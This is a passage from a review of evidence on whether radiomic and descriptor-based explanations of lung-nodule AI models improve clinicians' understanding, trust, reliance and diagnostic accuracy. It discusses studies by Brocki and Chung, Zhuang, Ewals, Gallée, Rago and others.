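Adding 107 radiomic features to the descriptors changed accuracy by between −0.008 and +0.007, which is at most about seven of the 854 nodules. Brocki and Chung nevertheless favour the combination, partly because other collections may lack radiologists' scores. They concede that many radiomic features are abstract statistics whose meaning clinicians may not find intuitive.

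However, the test favoured the descriptors, because the radiologists who scored them had also supplied the malignancy labels. "Malignant" meant that they had rated the nodule as suspicious, not that a biopsy had found cancer. On a small independent collection with established diagnoses, the descriptors reached an AUC of only 0.67, close to the 0.68 of the best entry in the original competition on those scans. The team could not compute radiomic features for that collection because it had no tumour outlines.

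A predicted descriptor can also mislead. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Discovery and Clinical Validation* notes that models of this type may encode unintended information. For instance, the network could learn to raise the "spiculation" score for any nodule that looks malignant. The score would then help the final classifier but no longer measure spikes.

### A model trained on descriptions

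In *Vision-Language Model-Based Semantic-Guided Imaging Biomarker for Early Lung Cancer Detection*, Zhuang, Tabatabaei and colleagues (2025) turned radiologists' scores into sentences and trained a model to place each nodule's image close to its own description in a shared numerical space. They also trained the model to predict a lung cancer diagnosis within a year. To describe a new nodule, the software compares the nodule's image with sentences such as "this nodule margin is spiculated" and "this nodule margin is smooth", and picks the closest. The method uses neither hand-crafted features nor a separate predictor for each descriptor.

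The AUC for cancer was 0.90 on 188 held-out patients, 56 of whom had cancer, and 0.76, 0.77 and 0.89 on three outside datasets. The descriptors varied more.

| Descriptor | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Clear or unclear margin | 0.86 |
| Attachment to the lining of the lung | 0.84 |
| Type of margin (such as smooth or spiculated) | 0.81 |
| Consistency (such as solid or ground-glass) | 0.81 |
| Shape | 0.67 |
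| Necrosis | 0.11 |

The figure for necrosis is close to meaningless because only 0.4% of the nodules had it, which would be about one nodule in the test set. The result for shape is more worrying, since a clinician would expect a model to tell round nodules from irregular ones, and sphericity directly measures how round a nodule is.

The vision-language model computes its descriptors and risk score separately from the same internal representation of the image, so changing "spiculated" to "smooth" would not change the score. In ConRad, the same correction would change the prediction, because the classifier uses the descriptors. The vision-language model's descriptors therefore describe the nodule but give only indirect evidence about why its score is high.

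Zhuang and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to the radiologists' scores alone. Its average AUC was 0.89, the same as the vision-language model's average before the team combined that model's five versions. A model trained only on images averaged 0.81. The radiologists' scores seem to contain most of the information needed for this task. However, the 19 items the radiologists recorded include their overall suspicion of cancer. If the regression used that item, part of its performance came from their final judgement.

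### Whether explanations still need hand-crafted texture

The evidence suggests that importance scores on radiomic features don't explain a model that judges whether a nodule is malignant. Brocki and Chung gained almost nothing from adding radiomic features to predicted descriptors, and Zhuang and colleagues reached a high AUC without any radiomic features. Neither result is conclusive, because Brocki and Chung predicted radiologists' opinions and Zhuang and colleagues did not compare their model with one built on radiomic features. Still, a clinician can check a predicted descriptor such as "spiculated margin" against the scan and see if it is wrong.

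Clinicians can check simple measurements as easily as descriptors. A model could compute diameter, volume, mean density and sphericity by formula and use a network for properties such as spiculation.

Texture features may still improve predictions of outcomes that the descriptors weren't designed for, such as survival or a gene mutation. In that case, including them is justified if they make predictions for new patients more accurate than volume alone does, but naming them in an explanation adds little. Even a clear descriptor helps only if clinicians use it to catch the model's mistakes, and experiments with radiologists are needed to test whether they do.

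## What happened when clinicians were shown feature-based explanations

The argument for radiomics includes the prediction that clinicians who know which features influenced a model's output will check that output and make better decisions. Researchers have tested versions of this prediction on doctors who read chest scans, but mostly with explanations in terms radiologists already use, such as diameter and margin, rather than radiomic features.

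### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

| Outcome | What it means | How a study can measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | the clinician can say correctly what the model or its explanation means | a quiz with right and wrong answers |
| Trust | the clinician believes in the model and is willing to act on it | agreement with statements such as "This model is trustworthy" |
| Reliance | the clinician changes a decision because of the model | decisions before and after seeing the output |
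| Accuracy | the decision is right | comparison with a biopsy, the patient's later history or an agreed reference |

Suppose a radiologist working alone is right about 80 nodules in 100 and a model is right about 90. A radiologist who copied the model every time would be right about 90 without understanding it. More trust would help on the 90 nodules the model gets right and do harm on the ten it gets wrong. An explanation is useful if it makes the radiologist trust the model less on those ten, which a rating of overall trust doesn't measure.

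### Twenty radiologists and a column of nodule characteristics

Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, measured all four outcomes for lung nodules. They recruited 16 radiologists, a nuclear radiologist and three residents from seven Dutch hospitals. Each participant assessed seven CT scans, first alone and then with the output of a neural network, which marked nodules and called each one benign or malignant with low, medium or high confidence. Half the participants also saw a column giving each nodule's long-axis diameter, solidity, margin and location.

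The network did not produce that column. Two expert radiologists had filled it in by hand, and the participants did not know this.

The team tested participants' understanding with 11 questions about what the system could and could not do. The average score rose from 5.7 to 8.6 after a short tutorial, and using the system on the seven scans did not raise it further, with or without the column. Participants said they struggled with the system's confidence figures. For example, when the system called a nodule malignant with "high confidence", it displayed a value of 0.38, meaning that 38% of nodules with that label were malignant.

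Trust, measured as the average rating of 12 statements, fell over the seven scans among participants who saw the column (p = 0.02) but did not change significantly among the others. The change in trust differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.03).

The column had no significant effect on reliance. In the 140 assessments, participants changed the number of nodules 27 times, the estimated probability of cancer 32 times and the follow-up advice 12 times. The team planned the study to detect a difference as large as 30% versus 10%, so it could have missed a smaller one. Participants usually became more confident after seeing the network's output. The paper's abstract reports no difference in confidence between the groups, but one of its regressions shows one (p = 0.02).

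Follow-up advice matched the guidelines in 94 of the 140 assessments before participants saw the output and in 100 afterwards. These totals combine both groups, so they do not show whether the column made a difference. They also make the network look better than it should, because all seven patients had lung cancer. Most changes were towards more nodules, a higher probability of cancer or an earlier scan, so a system that simply made radiologists more suspicious would also have looked helpful.

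Ewals and colleagues use participants' comments to explain the fall in trust. Some participants had noticed that nodules with the same listed size and appearance received different predictions, and the display did not show why. The team concludes that the extra information let radiologists see the network's inconsistencies, and that the lower trust may have been appropriate.

Another explanation is that the column misled the participants. The network made its predictions from the image, without using the listed characteristics. Differences in the image could have justified different predictions for two nodules with similar characteristics, and the participants would still have seen a contradiction. In ConRad, the model by Brocki and Chung, the classifier does use the predicted descriptors, so two nodules with identical inputs always get the same prediction. The Dutch result doesn't show how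 radiologists would judge a model like that.

On either interpretation, the participants noticed that the explanation did not match the prediction, as advocates of interpretability hope clinicians will. They could do so because they knew what a solid nodule with a smooth margin looks like.

### Explanations of wrong predictions

Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, tested explanations that are built into the model. Their network, Proto-Caps, first scores a nodule from 1 to 5 on attributes such as sphericity, margin, spiculation and texture (here, how solid the nodule is), then derives a malignancy score from what it has learned about those attributes. For each attribute, it can also show a prototype, a typical example from its training images.

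Six radiologists from Ulm, four of them senior, rated the malignancy of 36 nodules. For 12 nodules they saw only the model's malignancy score, for another 12 they also saw the attribute scores, and for the other 12 they saw the scores and the prototypes. The team chose the nodules so that the model was correct on half of them. A rating counted as accurate if it came within one point of the reference.

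| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malignancy score only | lowest | the baseline |
| Plus attribute scores | higher | about the same |
| Plus attribute scores and prototypes | highest | lower |

When the model was right, the radiologists were fairly confident in it regardless of how much explanation they saw, but when it was wrong, their confidence tended to rise with the amount of explanation. Five of the six still said that the attribute scores had helped them judge malignancy.

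The study is too small to support firm conclusions. Each condition used a different set of 12 nodules, so some of the differences could have arisen because one set was harder. The results are also only tendencies, which were not tested statistically. The radiologists saw a single slice without the patient's history, which may have made them more willing to defer to the model.

The even split between right and wrong predictions also makes the harm look more common than it would be in practice. Proto-Caps has a reported accuracy of 93%, so a radiologist would see a wrong prediction in about one case in 14. Explanations like these could therefore raise average accuracy, unless the loss on each wrong prediction was at least 13 times or so the gain on each right one. But clinicians need to be able to check a model so that they can catch its mistakes, and the fullest explanation made the radiologists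 do worse when the model was wrong.

A larger experiment with chest X-rays found a similar pattern for trust. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some explanations highlighted the relevant part of the image, and others showed similar images from earlier cases. Physicians tended to trust the diagnosis more quickly when they saw the highlighted image, whether or not the advice was accurate.

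In *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, Morton describes an experiment by Susanne Gaube's group in Munich. When the AI advice came with annotations on the X-ray, doctors in internal and emergency medicine became significantly more accurate. Radiologists became more confident, but their small gain in accuracy was not significant.

The best evidence that explanations help comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Radiologists judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. One group saw only the AI's output, and the other also saw a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on X-rays with a lesion and on those without, was 79.1% without the heatmap and 83.8% with it (95% confidence interval for the difference 1.1 to 8.3 points). Both groups found 90.4%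 of the lesions, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. These figures imply that the radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of the lesion-free X-rays without the heatmap and 77% with it.

A radiologist can check the area a heatmap highlights, but the heatmap helps only if that area is clinically relevant. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025), a radiologist with more than ten years of experience scored heatmaps from SHAP and other methods on 60 chest X-rays, from 0 for clinically irrelevant to 3 for fully relevant. Most scored 0, often because they highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. The scores reflect one person's judgement, and SHAP assigned importance to regions of an image rather than to named features.

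A radiomic explanation such as "high grey-level non-uniformity" does not identify a location in the tumour unless it comes with a map of the feature. The gain from heatmaps is therefore weak evidence that showing clinicians lists of features would help them.

### What clinicians say they want

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten nuclear medicine radiologists from eight UK institutions for their opinions about explanations of lung cancer staging. TNM staging records how far the tumour has grown (T), whether it has reached the lymph nodes (N) and whether it has spread to other organs (M). The radiologists staged patients with the help of a simulated AI system and saw three kinds of explanation: how much each input had contributed, higher-level clinical concepts, and a general account of how the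 algorithm worked.

The radiologists were more willing to adopt the system with any of the three explanations than as a black box (p < 0.05). They also rated the explanations useful for confirming or challenging the AI's staging (p < 0.001). The team used sign tests, which count how many people favour each side. With ten people and no ties, the test reaches p < 0.05 only if at least nine agree, so the preference was consistent.

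The radiologists' willingness to adopt a system doesn't show that they staged patients more accurately. The Ulm radiologists also called their explanations helpful, but the most detailed ones misled them more when the model was wrong. To learn whether the explanations improved staging, researchers would have to include wrong recommendations and compare the radiologists' staging, with and without each explanation, against a reference standard.

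*Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few surveys that mention radiomics to clinicians by name. The researchers sent 30 questions to 26 radiologists and 20 residents in one city. One question asked what makes a model explainable.

| Answer | Senior radiologists | Residents |
| --- | --- | --- |
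| It focuses on relevant features, "e.g., radiomics (quantitative imaging features)" | 86% | 70% |
| It shows heatmaps of the model's attention | 79% | 65% |
| It uses standard radiological terms and scoring systems, such as BI-RADS | 86% | 0% |

The top row is weak evidence of support for radiomics because the answer combines "relevant features", which hardly anyone would reject, with radiomics as an example. A radiologist who chose it may have been thinking of diameter or spiculation. When asked how they explain a diagnosis to colleagues, 96% chose important imaging features. Nobody had to interpret a texture feature, so the survey doesn't test whether respondents understand such features.

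It is also odd that no resident chose standard terms when nearly all the senior radiologists did. Residents learn these terms in training, so such a complete split could be due to a fault in the questionnaire.

In the survey, 42 of the 46 respondents said explainability was a precondition for trust, yet most said that a model without it could still enter their workflow if it consistently performed as well as radiologists.

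Other reviews also give a mixed picture of trust. Klimatsidas and colleagues reviewed 12 articles on doctors' experience of AI in lung cancer care. Doctors mostly treated AI as a second reader and found its results mentally taxing to interpret. Their trust was fragile and varied by case, and they often found explanations too technical or too simple. A wider review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. Some of this evidence only shows a correlation between two opinions. In one of the studies, 295 physicians in Taiwan were more inclined to trust AI if they found its results comprehensible, but a physician who likes AI may well give both answers.

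### Has anyone tested radiomic features on clinicians?

No published study seems to have shown clinicians the radiomic features behind a lung tumour prediction, with or without SHAP values, and measured whether they understood the features or made better decisions. The claim that these features explain a model's predictions to clinicians therefore seems untested for lung tumours, where researchers make it most often.

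Published models make it clear enough what a clinician would see. *Radiomic model with SHAP-based interpretability for predicting invasiveness of pure ground-glass nodules* presents SHAP as an answer to the black-box problem. The model had an AUC of 0.83 on test patients, against 0.73 for two simple density measures. Its top-ranked feature is log_sigma_2_0mm_3D_firstorder_Range, the difference between the highest and lowest values in the nodule after the scan is filtered with an LoG filter with a sigma of 2 mm. Only two voxels determine this value. A radiologist who worked this out might look for strong contrast at a scale of about 7 mm, but could not confirm it without the filtered scan.

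In other cancers, researchers have measured how accurately clinicians read scans with the help of radiomic models. *Automatic segmentation model and machine learning model grounded in ultrasound radiomics* reports such a test on masses beside the uterus. Less-experienced radiologists had an average AUC of 0.893 alone and 0.941 with the model, close to an experienced radiologist's 0.968. The study compared reading with and without the model, so it can't show whether an explanation contributed to the improvement.

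An explanation probably would not have helped much, because the feature that SHAP ranked first in that model is easy to misread. It is the GLCM's maximal correlation coefficient, the strongest correlation between neighbouring voxels that any renumbering of the grey levels could produce. For horizontal pairs, it is 0.67 in the blocky Patch A and 1 in the scattered Patch B, where every 2 or 3 sits beside a 1. A reader who took "correlation" to mean that neighbours look alike would wrongly expect Patch A to have the higher value.

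*PSMA-1007 PET/CT-based radiomics may help enhance the interpretation of bone focal uptakes* tested whether readers could tell metastases from harmless bright spots in the bones of men with prostate cancer. The radiomic model classified 92.1% of the spots correctly. Two less-experienced readers classified 83.7% and 54.4% correctly, and both improved significantly in a second round with the model's help, but expert readers did not. *AI assisted x ray radiomics boosts bone tumour classification* also reports the largest gains among junior readers.

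These results are good evidence that a radiomic score can help inexperienced readers. The readers may have improved simply because they relied on advice more accurate than their own judgement, which doesn't require understanding it. Explanations have been studied less. *The clinical implications and interpretability of computational medical imaging (radiomics)*, a review of brain tumour research, notes that few studies have evaluated explanations with clinicians' input.

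### Reading a SHAP chart of familiar variables

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, studied how well people understand SHAP charts when every variable has a plain meaning. They used QCancer, a calculator that estimates cancer risk from facts such as age, smoking and symptoms. Members of the public and medical students read about fictitious patients, and each saw one explanation of the risk: a SHAP chart, a chart made with a simpler method called Occlusion-1, or the Occlusion-1 results as text.

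Occlusion-1 changes one fact about a patient at a time to a healthy baseline and calculates how far the estimated risk falls. One 65-year-old heavy smoker with difficulty swallowing had an estimated 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet. Without the difficulty swallowing, the risk would be 30.8 points lower, or about 1%. If the patient were 40, it would be 28.7 points lower. These two reductions add up to far more than 31.9 because each symptom or risk factor matters more when others are present. SHAP values do add up, but no single SHAP value shows how the risk would change if the patient could swallow normally.

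Participants rated the Occlusion-1 explanations easier to understand and more trustworthy overall. When the team separated format from content, only the text version scored higher than the SHAP chart, so participants may simply have preferred sentences to charts. They were also medical students rather than specialists, and they rated their own understanding, which is weaker evidence than a correct answer.

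Rago and colleagues also describe two studies of general practitioners. In one, seeing the QCancer risk changed doctors' inclination to refer a patient in 26% of cases and their decision in only 3%, but the changed decisions agreed better with clinical guidelines. In a follow-up, adding a chart of how much each factor weighed in the prediction did not increase doctors' trust in the tool or their use of it. A study of intensive care doctors also found no benefit from showing these weights over showing the prediction alone. The doctors in all these studies knew what the variables meant, and a chart of wavelet textures would give them less information they could use than one of age and smoking.

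A proper test of feature-based explanations for lung nodules would be feasible. Radiologists could read the same nodules with a score alone, with the score and measurements such as diameter, or with the score and the top radiomic features. Some predictions would have to be wrong for reasons a person could discover, such as an outline that included a blood vessel. The researchers would ask the radiologists what each feature suggests about the scan, record any change of decision, and compare the decisions with biopsy results. Ewals and colleagues calculated that they needed 124 assessments to detect a large difference in how often radiologists change their minds, so a study that also looked for smaller effects on accuracy would need many more.

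### The case for validation over explanation

Many people in medicine would reply that results matter more than explanations. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it because patients got better, long before John Vane showed how it works in 1971. By the same reasoning, a radiomic score that reliably separates benign from malignant nodules should be used in the clinic even if nobody can picture its features.

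*Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, partly supports this position. It describes many radiomic features as "non-intuitive" and says that poorly explained models may need stronger evidence from tests on patients from other centres and from prospective evaluation in settings like those where hospitals will use them. Many radiologists surveyed by Ketabi and colleagues seem to agree, since they rank a model's performance and stated confidence above the quality of its explanations.

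*Radiogenomics*, a review of research linking scans to genes, acknowledges the argument but still calls explainability critical, because clinicians need to know what a tool is for and what mistakes it can make. Clinicians do need to know these things, but they can learn much of this without an explanation of each prediction. Participants in the Dutch study understood the system much better after a tutorial that showed its typical successes and errors, and the column of characteristics did not measurably improve their understanding.

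Validation is also limited because it measures performance across groups of patients. A model that is right 90% of the time can still be wrong about a particular nodule because someone outlined it poorly. An explanation might reveal this, but so would showing the outline, which any radiologist can judge.

Unlike aspirin, which is the same molecule in every hospital, a texture feature can change with the radiation dose, reconstruction method and slice thickness. Evidence from one scanner may not hold for another, so a radiomic model needs testing on the equipment and settings of the hospitals that will use it. In a review of explainable AI in cancer imaging, Fotopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that few models were reproducible or in clinical use.
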